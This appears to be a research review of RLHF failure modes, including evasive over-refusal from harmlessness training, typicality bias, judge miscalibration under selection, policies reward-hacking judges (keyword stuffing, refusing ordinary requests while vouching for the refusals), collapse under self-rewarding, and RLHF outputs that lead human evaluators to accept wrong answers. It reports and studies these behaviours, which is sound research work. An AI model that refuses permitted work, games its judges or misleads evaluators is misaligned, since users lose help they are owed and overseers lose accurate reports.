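Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes early chat models that gave the same exaggerated reply to anything remotely sensitive. They would recommend therapy to users who expressed any displeasure.

The problem came from how Anthropic collected its data. Contractors tried to provoke the model into harmful replies. At each turn they chose the more harmful of two replies and continued the conversation from it, which let them explore the model's weaknesses. Anthropic trained the reward model to prefer the less harmful reply, but the data contained few skilful responses to harmful requests. A policy could therefore get a very good harmlessness score by detecting risky requests and replying "I can't answer that", which is much easier to learn than being helpful.

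The raters' standard left out the value of explaining an objection. By that standard, they were right to judge a refusal the less harmful reply, and more accurate raters would have led to the same refusals. So although a refusal is very easy to judge as harmless, that is not why the model refused.

Later that year, Anthropic changed both the training and the standard for judging replies. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) first had a model criticise and revise its own replies to harmful requests, then trained it on the revisions. A language model then replaced the human raters for harmlessness, comparing each pair of replies using one of 16 written principles chosen at random. The researchers also told the people who compared the finished models to prefer the reply that explained its objection when two replies were equally harmless.

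Under the new instructions, the harmlessness rating of a model trained on the old data fell late in its training. Bai and colleagues suspect that the model was becoming more evasive, which was rewarded under the old instructions but penalised under the new ones. They describe the new model as virtually never evasive.

With too much training, Bai and colleagues' new model still gave formulaic replies, telling most people who sent it hostile prompts that they were "valid, valued, and cared for". Rewording the principles to discourage overreaction seemed to help. When the judging model reasoned step by step before choosing, its verdicts were almost always nearly certain, and the policy trained on them gave more extreme replies. Limiting the judge's probabilities to between 40% and 60% made the reward more cautious and produced better, less formulaic replies. To match a 99% verdict, the reward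 model has to score the preferred reply 4.6 points above the other, but a 60% verdict requires a gap of only 0.4.

Human raters don't generally favour refusals. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) finds that refusal does little to distinguish the answers people chose from those they rejected. Anthropic's 2022 reward models sometimes favoured wrong answers over admissions of ignorance. On a question about US presidential elections, they scored a detailed answer that put the number of electors at 270 (there are 538) far above one that admitted not knowing. Raters may reward refusals when they are looking for harm and confident errors when they are looking for helpfulness.

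### A taste for the typical

Raters' liking for familiar text is much closer to selection for ease of judging. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) calls this liking typicality bias and traces it to several findings in psychology. People tend to think content is truer and better when it is easy to take in, an effect of what psychologists call processing fluency. They also come to like what they have met often, and they examine information less critically when it fits what they already believe. These effects make an answer seem easy to judge but don't make anyone's verdict more accurate.

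The paper models a rater's reward as

$$r(x,y) = r_{\text{true}}(x,y) + \alpha \log \pi_0(y \mid x) + \epsilon(x)$$

where $\pi_0(y \mid x)$ is the probability that a base model gives to answer $y$, $\epsilon$ is noise that depends only on the prompt, and $\alpha$ measures the taste for typical text. To estimate $\alpha$, the researchers took 6,874 pairs of answers from a public dataset in which raters had scored correctness and helpfulness separately. The two answers in each pair had the same correctness score. The estimate was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another. On these figures, an answer one standard deviation more typical than its rival has about a 59% chance of being rated more helpful.

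Correctness is only part of quality, so some of this preference may be justified. A clearly organised answer may be both more predictable and more helpful. The paper's second test has the same problem. In four preference datasets, base models gave the preferred answer a higher probability than the other in about 52% to 62% of pairs, but those pairs weren't matched for quality at all. GPT-4 had also labelled one of the datasets.

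Even a small bias can matter after optimisation. With a KL penalty of size $\beta$, the ideal policy gives each answer a probability proportional to $\pi_0 \, e^{r/\beta}$, a result that *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) derives by treating training as a problem of inference. Substituting the biased reward gives

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_0(y \mid x)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\; e^{\,r_{\text{true}}(x,y)/\beta}$$

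The noise term disappears because it is the same for every answer to the prompt. Suppose a base model knows three equally good jokes about coffee and tells them 50%, 30% and 20% of the time. If $\alpha/\beta = 2$, the trained policy tells them 78%, 17% and 5% of the time. Because the jokes are equally good, this shift comes entirely from differences in typicality. In the paper's illustration, a trained model tells the same joke five times in a row, about a coffee that files a police report because it got mugged.

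The strength of the effect in practice is less clear, because the researchers estimated $\alpha$ from the *average* log-probability per token, while the formula uses the total for the whole answer. For a 100-token answer, an estimate of 0.57 corresponds to an $\alpha$ of only 0.0057. With $\beta = 0.1$, the exponent is then 1.06, which changes very little, whereas putting 0.57 straight into the formula gives 6.7. The smaller $\alpha$ can still produce an exponent of 6.7 if $\beta$ is 0.001, as it was in Anthropic's training, but only if training fully reaches the ideal policy.

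The proposed remedy needs no training. The user asks for five jokes with their probabilities instead of one joke, so that the most typical response is a varied list. People rated the diversity of the results from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar).

| Task | One answer per request | A list of answers | A list with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
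| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For jokes, nearly all of the gain came from asking for a list. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) likewise finds that asking for probabilities too works about as well as simply asking for many answers. The basic version of the method slightly lowered the average quality of stories, from 59.3 to 56.5 as scored by another model, though more elaborate versions lowered it less. The remedy does show that the model can still produce the other jokes, but training has changed which one comes out first.

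### The poems that readers liked better

A study of poetry suggests that readers' preference for easy text can outweigh a difference in quality that experts consider large. Porter and Machery (2024), in *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry*, gave non-expert readers poems by ChatGPT and by famous poets. The readers identified the source correctly only 46.6% of the time, slightly worse than guessing, and rated the AI poems higher for qualities such as rhythm and beauty. Porter and Machery suggest that the AI poems were easier to understand because they were simpler, and that readers mistook the complexity of the human poems for incoherence produced by AI.

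According to a Nature Asia press release, 696 people took part in the rating experiment. Those who believed a poem came from an AI rated it lower on 13 qualities, whether a person or an AI had written it. A label was enough to change the readers' ratings, so they were not applying a settled standard of their own.

Whether these readers were wrong to favor the AI poems depends on what poems are for. The computer scientist Ernest Davis objects in a reply titled *ChatGPT's Poetry is Incompetent and Banal* (2024). If true quality means what a careful critic would value, training on these readers' ratings would lower it. If it means the pleasure of a reader who spends a minute on a poem, the AI poems may have been better. The same ratings fit both standards, so a reward model could not distinguish between them from the ratings alone.

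Training on human preferences might give models the same taste, creating a feedback loop when those models judge other models. Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, looked for this in two families of small open models. They had the model from each stage of training write short stories, then judge pairs of stories by the other family.

The trained models wrote more predictable stories. Measured by the base model of the other family, their stories were 7% to 9% less surprising per token in one family and about 24% to 25% less in the other. Their preference for predictable stories as judges hardly changed. When they were asked which story was better, no trained judge's estimated preference for the more predictable one grew by as much as one percentage point, though with only ten prompts a shift of up to about five points remains possible. Training did make the judges more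 sensitive to length and to the order of the stories. When asked which text was more *creative*, one trained judge chose a version of a story with its words in scrambled order 87% of the time.

This is some evidence against the loop, but only for small models. *One Bias After Another* (2026) finds signs that reward models also favour the recognisable style of model families common in their training data, such as Llama and Qwen.

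### Where tastes differ

On most open-ended prompts there is no single best answer, and raters disagree. Jiang and colleagues collected 25 ratings for each of 750 answers and 25 comparisons for each of 500 pairs, then checked how well models' scores tracked the human averages. They tested 56 language models, six reward models and four models prompted to act as judges. The scores tracked human ratings less well when answers were of similar quality or when raters disagreed. Jiang and colleagues argue that reward models assign different scores to answers that people like equally on average, so the model being trained learns to favor one of them too much.

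The drop is real, but it is weaker evidence of bad judging than it appears, because part of it would occur even if the judges were equally accurate everywhere. In the earlier model of random errors, if quality and error both have variance 1, the correlation between score and quality is 0.71. Among answers of similar quality, where the variance of quality is only 0.25, the correlation falls to 0.45 even though the judge's errors are no larger. Disagreement among the human raters has a related effect, because it makes their average less precise.

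Random errors of this kind would also make answers repetitive rather than bland. A reward model that breaks ties arbitrarily will sometimes favour a strange metaphor, and the policy will then repeat that metaphor. The errors would produce blandness only if they favoured typical answers, which is the previous cause again. They also differ from selection for ease of judging, because the problem here is that the reward model scores hard cases as though they were easy.

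### Staying close to the starting model

The KL penalty in the formula above helps preserve variety. If every answer earned the same reward, the optimal policy would be the starting model, with all its diversity.

The reward narrows the output when the penalty is weak. Suppose two answers start out equally likely and 60% of raters prefer the first, which gives it a reward about 0.4 higher. With a penalty weight of $\beta = 1$, the ideal policy gives the first answer 60% of the time, matching the share of raters who prefer it. With $\beta = 0.1$, it gives that answer 98% of the time.

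The penalty does much less to prevent evasion. If the starting model refuses one sensitive question in a thousand, a policy that always refuses has a KL divergence from that model of only $\log 1000$, or 6.9, on such questions. With Anthropic's $\beta$ of 0.001, the penalty lowers the reward by 0.007 points.

*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that a KL penalty does not reliably control an advanced agent when the starting model is a Bayesian predictor of how some trusted person behaves. Such a predictor is never quite certain, so it gives some probability to things the person would not do, and that limits the penalty for doing them. Present systems are too weak to show exactly this failure, but the researchers fine-tuned a language model and found evidence that the result could matter in practice. Their theoretical alternative is to forbid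 anything the trusted person *might* not do. That rule would be safer for a powerful agent, but it would presumably make creative writing duller.

Studies that follow models through training also suggest that the KL penalty is not the main cause of lost diversity. Karouzos and colleagues measured diversity in Olmo 3, an open model family whose developers released a checkpoint after every training stage. The Think version first learns to imitate long reasoning traces from two other models, while the Instruct version learns from a wider mix of sources. Both then go through direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on comparisons without a separate reward model, followed by reinforcement learning on checkable tasks with no KL penalty. A third version, RL-Zero, applies reinforcement learning directly to the base model. The table shows changes in diversity, averaged over 15 tasks, as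 a percentage of the base model's diversity.

| Version | Imitation | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93 |

Most of the loss came from imitation, before any overseer had compared two of the model's outputs. Nik Khah and Bahreini also found that almost all of the fall in surprise happened at the imitation stage. Preferences may still have played a part earlier, since the models being imitated had their own training. But *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) finds that imitation can also leave outputs too varied, depending on the model and the data.

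Instruct's 23-point drop under DPO shows that training on comparisons can make a model's answers much less varied if they are still varied beforehand. Karouzos and colleagues also cite a finding by Kirk and others that RLHF makes a model's answers more alike, both for the same prompt and across different prompts.

### Dropping the disputed comparisons

Developers who discard comparisons that raters found difficult are selecting directly for ease of judging. Anthropic's 2022 helpfulness and harmlessness data excluded every comparison in which the contractor expressed only the weakest available preference, so the reward model was never trained on comparisons that a person had considered nearly even.

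A simple calculation shows what such filters can do. Suppose that 59% of raters prefer the more typical of two equally correct answers, as the estimate of typicality bias implies for answers one standard deviation apart. If one rater judges each pair, the reward model learns a lead of $\log(0.59/0.41)$, or 0.36. Now let three raters judge each pair, and keep the pair only if all three agree. The typical answer wins

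$$\frac{0.59^3}{0.59^3 + 0.41^3} \approx 75\%$$

of the pairs that survive, and its lead is 1.09, exactly three times as large. In general, requiring $k$ independent raters to agree multiplies the lead by $k$, which affects the ideal policy in the same way as dividing the KL coefficient by $k$. If the two answers start out equally likely and $\beta$ is 0.5, the policy gives the typical one 67% of the time without the filter and 90% of the time with it.

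The filter strengthens the majority's preference whether or not that preference is for bland answers. Most raters may be reacting to an error in a proof or to a lack of rhyme, and the arithmetic is the same. If 59% of raters prefer an answer because it is correct, the filter raises the share of right verdicts to 75%, which is why developers use it. Real filters are milder than this one because they usually tolerate some disagreement.

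Developers can keep the near-ties instead. *Direct Diversity Optimization for Diverse Successful Trajectories in Preference Post-Training* (2026) describes versions of DPO that treat similarly preferred answers as ties rather than naming an arbitrary winner. The survey *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes DivPO, which filters for answers that are rare but good.

Penalizing uncertainty can have a similar effect to typicality bias. Suppose a reward model's variance rises by $c$ for every unit by which $\log \pi_0$ falls, because unusual answers are further from its training data. Subtracting $\lambda$ times the variance then adds $\lambda c \log \pi_0$ to the reward, along with a constant. This term has the same form as typicality bias, with $\lambda c$ in place of $\alpha$, so by choosing to penalize uncertainty, the developers have in effect added a preference for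 typical answers.

However, the assumption may not hold. Some ensembles are no less certain about unfamiliar material, and in Sun and colleagues' examples, the policy that refused harmless questions was the one trained without a penalty for uncertainty. Karouzos and colleagues varied the data and the stages of training, but not the filtering of comparisons or the penalty, so their figures don't measure how much either one reduces diversity. Measuring that would require training two policies from the same set of comparisons, one with the filter or penalty and one without, and comparing their diversity at equal quality.

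### When a bland answer is the right one

Everyone who asks for the safe dose of a medicine needs the same standard answer, and varied answers would be dangerous. In tasks like this, a loss of diversity may only be a loss of errors. To distinguish lost errors from lost good answers, Karouzos and colleagues used tasks with checkable answers and measured diversity again among only the correct outputs. On one set of programming problems, only 38% of the loss remained, so most of the lost variety had been wrong programs. On a test of following formatting instructions, 83% remained, so most of the lost variety had been good alternatives.

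Lower diversity can also accompany better writing. The base model's 16 stories for a prompt were about as varied as 6.9 completely different stories, while the finished Think and Instruct models' stories were about as varied as 2.6. Yet the finished models' stories won more than 97% of comparisons with the base model's. RL-Zero kept almost all of its diversity, but its stories won only about half of their comparisons. These results are less impressive than they sound, because another language model did the judging and a base model, which has not been trained to follow instructions, is easy to beat. They do show that selecting for diversity alone would favour the worse stories.

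The two sides of this argument are partly talking about different things. Overseers usually judge the quality of a single output, while diversity is a property of a collection, so each output can improve while the collection becomes less diverse. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* reports a similar finding by Doshi and Hauser, in which help from AI raised the ratings of human writers' individual stories but made the stories more alike. An overseer who reads one output at a time cannot notice the repetition, even if each judgment is accurate.

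This hardly matters to a person who reads one story. It matters more for brainstorming, which made up about 15% of the open-ended requests that Jiang and colleagues collected, because people who ask for a business idea would like one that others did not receive. It may matter most for contested questions of value. The Think model lost 78% of the base model's diversity on a set of conversations about such topics.

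## Does a well-calibrated judge stay calibrated once outputs are selected by it?

A judge is calibrated on a set of outputs when its scores match how often those outputs are right. Developers usually measure calibration on ordinary samples from a model. They then use the judge to pick the best of many samples or to train a policy, which produces a different set of outputs, and the judge may not be calibrated on that set.

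### Calibrated on every prompt, or only on average

Suppose a judge is calibrated on each prompt separately. If the policy answered one prompt a million times, 80% of the answers scored at 80% would be right, and the same would hold for every other prompt. Best-of-n then leaves the judge calibrated. Selection depends only on the scores, so once we know that the winning answer scored 80%, the fact that it won tells us nothing more about whether it is right. If $Y = 1$ means that an answer is right, $S$ is its score and $x$ is the prompt, then for independent samples

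$$\Pr(Y = 1 \mid S = s,\, x,\, \text{chosen}) = \Pr(Y = 1 \mid S = s,\, x) = s$$

This doesn't contradict the optimizer's curse, because a score that is calibrated on each prompt already allows for noise.

The usual test of calibration pools answers to many prompts, so it can only show that a judge is calibrated on average, which is a much weaker property than being calibrated on each prompt. Suppose half of all prompts are easy and half are hard, and the judge gives only high or low scores. On easy prompts, half the samples score high and all of those are right. On hard prompts, 5% score high and all of those are wrong. Every low-scoring answer is wrong. If one answer is sampled per prompt, high-scoring answers are right 91% of the time, so a judge that gives them a 91% chance of being right and the rest 0% is perfectly calibrated on average.

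| Samples per prompt | Easy prompts with a high-scoring winner | Hard prompts with a high-scoring winner | High-scoring winners that are right | All winners that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 5% | 91% | 25% |
| 4 | 94% | 19% | 83% | 47% |
| 16 | 100% | 56% | 64% | 50% |
| 64 | 100% | 96% | 51% | 50% |

Each extra sample on a hard prompt is another chance for a wrong answer to get a high score. With 64 samples, only 51% of the high-scoring winners are right, though the judge still reports 91%.

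Selection has still doubled the share of right answers, from 25% to 50%. The harm is to people who use the score to decide which answers need checking. Selection can also discard right answers. If a fifth of the low-scoring answers to hard prompts were right, accuracy on those prompts would fall from 19% with one sample to below 1% with 64.

Zhuang, Su and colleagues (2026), in *StartLux-Decision*, prove a general version of this result. They assume that answers to easier problems tend to get higher scores and that, among answers with the same score, those to easier problems are at least as likely to be right. Under these assumptions, the accuracy of winners with a given score never rises as n grows. An answer that scores 85% is more likely to win on a hard problem, where the other answers tend to score lower, so winning with 85% is evidence that the problem was hard.

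### Scores on selected answers

Zhuang and colleagues measured the effect with their own 9-billion-parameter judge. Among single answers that it scored between 80% and 90%, 92% were right. Among answers in the same score range that it had picked as the best of 32, 78% were right, so the judge went from slightly underconfident to overconfident. Recalibrating on single answers did not prevent this. When judges picked the best of 16 answers, the recalibrated scores for the selected answers were too high in 111 of 113 pairings of a judge with an answering model. The gap between score and accuracy grew with the number of candidates in all 126 runs.

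Developers often use such scores to set a threshold above which they accept answers without further checks. Zhuang and colleagues set thresholds using single answers so that at most 5% of accepted answers should be wrong. After best-of-16 selection, the error rate exceeded 5% in 44 of 67 pairings. When they set the thresholds using selected answers instead, the error rate didn't exceed 5% in any pairing.

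Balaji (2026), in *Certified by Abstention*, set thresholds using at most a few hundred labelled maths problems. In three of the four main combinations of model and score, errors among accepted answers were below the target with one sample but 12% to 52% above it with 32. In the fourth, best-of-n improved the answers enough to keep errors well below the target. These figures are rough, because the method found a usable threshold in only 3% to 14% of trials. Setting the threshold on selected answers restored the guarantee, but in three of the four combinations it accepted at most 0.5% of answers.

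A judge can do better if its score takes the difficulty of the prompt into account. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017) introduced *multicalibration* as a standard of fairness. It requires scores to be calibrated on every group that a given class of computations can identify. This is stronger than calibration on average but doesn't require a separate guarantee for every prompt. For best-of-n, a useful group is the set of prompts on which the other candidates scored badly. Among answers that Zhuang's judge scored between 80% and 90%, 76% were right when the other candidates had low scores and 98% when they had high ones.

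Zhuang and colleagues therefore predicted whether the winner was right from its score, the average score of all the candidates, and the number of candidates (n). They fitted similar corrections for systems that send uncertain questions to a slower or larger model. Across 184 settings of both kinds, confidence ranged from 12 points below accuracy to 21 points above it before correction. After correction, the gap was never more than 2.7 points. On datasets the correction had not been fitted to, confidence was still up to 6.1 points too high.

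Another approach is to let the judge read all the candidates together. *Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers* (2026) finds that such a judge is better calibrated on the answers it chooses than judges that read one answer at a time. With 64 candidates per problem, it chose a correct answer for 58.7% of problems from a maths contest, compared with 55.2% for the best alternative.

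A judge can stay calibrated after selection and still be useless for choosing between answers. If it gave every answer to a prompt the same score, equal to the policy's accuracy on that prompt, it would stay calibrated, but its choices would be random.

Real judges partly resemble this one. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5 score four answers to each of 5,000 prompts. Its scores correlated with a reference score at 0.47 overall, but at only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt. Choosing by its scores captured 21% of the improvement that perfect choices would have brought over random ones. The judge used only about 20 different scores and gave both answers the same score in two-thirds of pairs. In a separate test on pairs of answers, asking directly which was better raised the captured share from 21% to 61%, so the judge could tell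 apart many answers that its scores did not separate.

### Training changes the answers behind a score

Unlike best-of-n, reinforcement learning can change which answers receive a given score, even on a single prompt.

A judge calibrated on each prompt stays calibrated if its score is the reward $r$ and training reaches the optimal policy under a KL penalty. That policy is proportional to $\pi_0\, e^{r/\beta}$, so on each prompt it multiplies the probabilities of all answers with the same score by the same factor, and the fraction of those answers that are correct does not change. A judge calibrated only on average across prompts can still become overconfident, because high scores become more common on hard prompts, as they do under best-of-n.

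In practice, training changes a network's weights, which makes whole kinds of answer more or less common instead of adjusting each answer separately, and a policy learns some kinds more easily than others. Suppose that four-fifths of the answers a judge scores at 80% on some prompt are careful solutions, which are always right, and one-fifth are bluffs, which are always wrong. If training makes bluffs four times as common relative to careful solutions, only half the answers with that score are right, so the judge is now overconfident even though its scores haven't changed.

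Researchers have rarely measured a judge's calibration on a policy's own answers during training. Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, did so for a judge built by their company, FuturixAI. The judge has about 26 billion parameters and estimates the probability that an answer is correct without seeing the known answer. They calibrated it on 1,024 maths answers written by four other models, then used it to train a policy with 1.7 billion parameters for 100 steps. For comparison, they trained the same policy with an ordinary judge built on the same underlying model and calibrated on the same answers.

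| Judge | Calibration error on the answers used to calibrate it | Calibration error on the policy's answers during training |
|---|---|---|
| FuturixAI's judge | 0.048 | 0.074 |
| Ordinary judge | 0.062 | 0.141 |

Calibration error here is the average gap between the stated probability and the share of answers that were right. It rose for both judges, but much of the rise may come from judging a different model's answers rather than from training. The average score from FuturixAI's judge stayed 4 to 6 points below the policy's true accuracy for all 100 steps. If the policy had been learning to exploit the judge, the scores should have risen relative to accuracy.

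The policy's accuracy on a standard maths test also rose, from 72.2% to 76.8%. It reached 76.9% when the reward came from the known answers and 72.8% when rewards were random.

The result was worse when Agnihotri and Kapoor trained only on the 1,758 problems that the starting policy usually failed. The judge gave answers to these problems an average 28% probability of being right, but only 17% were. Like the judge in the first example, it had been calibrated on a mixture of easy and hard problems and was overconfident on the hard ones. The policy still improved, to 74.1%, compared with 75.3% when the reward came from known answers. The experiments covered only maths and used one training run per reward, so they can't show whether the judge would stay reliable over longer training or on other tasks.

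Poor calibration may also matter less for training than for deciding whether to trust an answer. The algorithm compared each answer's score with the average score of eight answers to the same problem, so an error that raised all eight scores equally had no effect. The ordinary judge had almost twice the calibration error, but the policy trained with it reached 75.5%, too close to 76.8% to tell the two apart.

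### Agreement on fixed data does not predict results in training

Developers often test a judge by measuring its agreement with a trusted judge on a fixed set of answers. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) examined whether this agreement predicts how well the judge works in training. As in Gao's experiments, the trusted judge was a large model, in this case gpt-oss-120b. It scored answers from 0 to 9, and smaller judges learned to imitate it from about 164,000 examples.

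Some of the smaller judges gave a score immediately, while others reasoned first. Most of the reasoning judges began by imitating the reference judge's reasoning. A few learned by reinforcement learning alone, with a reward for matching the reference judge's scores. The researchers then trained small policies against each judge and had the reference judge score the policies' answers. In the table, 100 means perfect agreement and 0 means the agreement expected by chance.

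| Judge used in training | Agreement with reference judge on fixed data | Reference judge's final ratings of the policies |
|---|---|---|
| 4B, reasoning, reinforcement learning alone | 85.1 | Low |
| 4B, reasoning, imitated the reference judge's reasoning | 85.9 | High |
| 8B, reasoning, reinforcement learning alone | 86.0 | Low |
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Low |
| 8B, reasoning, imitated the reference judge's reasoning | 89.3 | High |
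| 14B, no reasoning, given criteria for each prompt | 89.7 | Low |

The agreement scores barely predicted the outcome. The judges at 85.9 and 86.0 produced opposite results, and the judge with the highest agreement failed. Most of the policies ended with nearly the highest possible score from the judge that had trained them, regardless of how the reference judge scored them. Larger judges without reasoning delayed the decline but didn't prevent it, and neither did a KL penalty. The fixed test used answers from other models, so it didn't measure how the judges would score the unusual answers the policies later learned to write.

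The high ratings were misleading as well. Liu and colleagues read 100 answers from one of the highly rated policies and found that it consistently refused ordinary requests and then vouched for its own refusals. The reference judge approved of these answers, and it still failed to detect the behaviour after the researchers rewrote its instructions to target it.

The same policy did well on a public benchmark with a different judge, GPT-4.1, which had played no part in the training. On the creative-writing prompts, it had a win rate of about 90% against answers from Gemini 2.0 Flash and ranked above several much stronger models. But GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss-120b both come from OpenAI, so they may share more weaknesses than unrelated judges would.

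The most likely explanation is that the reasoning judges learned the reference judge's mistakes along with its reasoning. The reference judge could usually detect when a policy had exploited a judge that didn't reason, but it made the same mistake when the exploited judge had imitated its reasoning. A high rating in the table therefore means that the training judge and the reference judge agreed about the policy's answers, but both may have been wrong.

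*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) reports a simpler case, in which an automatic improvement process learned to add keywords that its judge favoured. This raised the score from 23.1% to 80.0% without a real gain in precision. The developers also found that refining a judge's instructions on ten examples improved its fit to those ten but not to human judgement in general.

### When the policy is its own judge

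For problems without known answers, some researchers derive the reward from the policy itself. They may reward confidence, for instance by giving higher rewards to answers whose tokens had higher probability under the policy. Or they may sample many answers to a problem and reward those that match the most common one. Both methods rely on the starting model being right more often when it is confident or consistent. But because the policy is also the judge, training the policy changes the judge too.

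Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, trained a 7-billion-parameter maths model by sampling 32 answers to each problem and rewarding those that agreed with the majority. With two sets of training problems, the model's best accuracy on other tests matched what training with known answers achieved. With a harder set, accuracy improved just as quickly at first, peaked after about 400 to 600 steps, and then collapsed. Peak accuracy was about twice the starting model's with all three training sets.

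As accuracy collapsed, the reward rose sharply. The model had begun to write nearly random text followed by the same final answer, whatever the problem. All the samples agreed, so they all earned full reward. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a model that correctly works out that a solution needs 68.4 grams of sugar, then gives 0 as its final answer. It also answers 0 to a question about a spinning wheel after deriving the right result.

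The early gains have a simple explanation. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, show that if $p$ is the probability of the most common answer, the ideal policy after one round of training gives it probability

$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta} + 1 - p}$$

With $\beta = 1$, an answer that starts at 40% rises to 64%, 83% and 93% over three such rounds, and eventually approaches 100%. If that answer is right, the model becomes reliable on the problem. If it is wrong and the right answer started at 35%, training gradually eliminates the right answer. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves a similar result. Agreement approaches 100% whether the leading answer is right or wrong, so it no longer distinguishes right answers from wrong ones.

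If the most common answer to each problem never changed, the model's accuracy on those problems would rise to what the starting model could already achieve by majority vote. This would explain the early gains and the levelling off, but not why a model would start giving the same answer to every problem. Shafayat and colleagues point out that doing so also earns the maximum reward, and they suggest that on hard problems it may be easier for a model to learn this than to learn to solve them.

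He and colleagues compared five rewards of this kind on a model with 1.7 billion parameters. Accuracy rose and then fell with nearly all the settings they tried, and even the most stable combination collapsed after about 1,000 steps. The failures depended on the reward:

- Multiplying together the probabilities of all the tokens favoured very short answers, because each extra token lowers the product.
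- Rewarding low uncertainty per token favoured repetition, since repeated text is easy to predict.
- Majority voting, and a measure of how far the model's predictions were from uniform guessing, declined more slowly.

They also trained the model on 25 problems, one at a time, using a reward for confidence. In 22 cases, the model only became more confident in the answer it already preferred, whether right or wrong. However, training could still help with other problems. In a further test, the model trained separately on six problems where its preferred answer was mostly wrong, and each time it learned to solve two problems it had not trained on. Greater confidence can evidently help wherever the model's preferences are already good.

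Several changes make collapse less likely:

- *Stopping early.* Shafayat and colleagues found that accuracy peaked at nearly the same step on different tests, so a small set of problems with known answers was enough to choose when to stop.
- *Fixing the labels.* When the starting model's majority answers served as labels throughout, training was stable and reached similar accuracy. A policy can't match fixed labels by giving one answer to every problem.
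- *Choosing easier problems.* Training on the third of the hard set where the starting model agreed with itself most often prevented collapse for three passes through the data. Accuracy was comparable to training on the whole set with known answers.
- *Using few problems.* On a test of 30 problems, the model soon settled on an answer to each, after which the reward gave it little reason to change further.
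- *Rephrasing the questions.* *Co-rewarding* (2025) reports that rewarding agreement between answers to a question and to a reworded version stayed stable where ordinary majority voting declined sharply. In principle, one universal answer would still earn full reward.

The third method selects problems, rather than answers, for ease of judging. It works because the starting model's agreement with itself was a fairly good guide to correctness, and because choosing the problems before training prevents the policy from influencing the choice.

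Later methods monitor training for signs of trouble. One of them, TTRL-Guard, intervenes when right answers start to disappear from the votes, according to the survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026). The survey adds that the reward still depends on the model's own distribution of answers, so it can't guarantee correctness.

Agreement can also rise faster than accuracy during training. *From the Inside Out* (2026) tracked the share of samples that gave the most common answer. This share grew much faster under majority voting than under training with known answers, without a matching gain in accuracy.

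Training with known answers does not keep a model's confidence calibrated either. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) finds that this training worsens models' overconfidence. A reward for correct answers does not teach a model to express doubt about its wrong ones. A model trained this way may therefore be a worse judge of its own answers, even though it gets more of them right.

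## Do models trained on human approval leave people confidently wrong?

If people notice that a policy's outputs have got worse, they can stop its training even when the reward model still gives high scores. But if the outputs fool people too, they won't know to stop it. Wen and colleagues tested whether ordinary RLHF can produce outputs that fool people when nobody is trying to make the model deceptive. They found that it can, but researchers who later examined their code dispute how ordinary the training was.

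### Where the extra approval came from

Wen and colleagues used two tasks with known answers. In the first, a model with 7 billion parameters answered questions about stories of about 5,000 tokens, choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. In the second, another model of the same size wrote Python programs for hard algorithmic problems, each with about 34 tests. They trained policies with three different rewards:

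- *Task-specific (reading).* A reward model learned from people's verdicts on arguments about such stories.
- *General (reading).* A reward model learned from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers to their own prompts.
- *Simple tests (programming).* A program earned reward if it passed the two easiest tests for its problem. In a pilot study, people had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program.

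The third reward approximated human judgment fairly well. It correlated with evaluators' verdicts at 0.59, while two evaluators' verdicts correlated with each other at 0.63. True correctness correlated with the verdicts at only 0.49.

Thirty-five people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, then judged the reading answers. They could consult the story and had three minutes per answer. Ten students with Python experience judged the programs. They had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. Neither group knew whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF.

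| Task and reward | Rise in approval (points) | Wrong verdicts, before and after (%) | False positive rate, before and after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific | 6.0 | 42.9, 58.5 | 41.0, 65.1 |
| Reading, general | 9.4 | 40.8, 48.2 | 46.7, 70.2 |
| Programming, simple tests | 14.3 | 31.3, 45.7 | 29.6, 47.9 |

The false positive rate is the share of wrong outputs that evaluators accepted as right. Correctness barely changed in any of the three settings. With the task-specific reward, evaluators were wrong more than half the time, which is worse than random guessing.

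The first two columns of figures also show where the extra approval came from. Accepting one more output raises the approval rate, and it also raises the rate of wrong verdicts if the output is wrong or lowers it if the output is right. If correctness stayed the same, the programmers accepted about 14 more wrong programs per 100 after RLHF and no more right ones. With the task-specific reward, readers accepted about 11 more wrong answers per 100 and about 5 fewer right ones. With the general reward, they accepted about 8 more wrong answers per 100 and about 1 more right one.

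Careless judging does not explain the result. Evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds versus 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them. Nine of the ten programmers and more than 70% of the readers made more errors judging the model's outputs after RLHF. The programming result is statistically weaker than the other two (p = 0.049 versus 0.003), as expected with ten judges.

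### Harder to read and easier to approve

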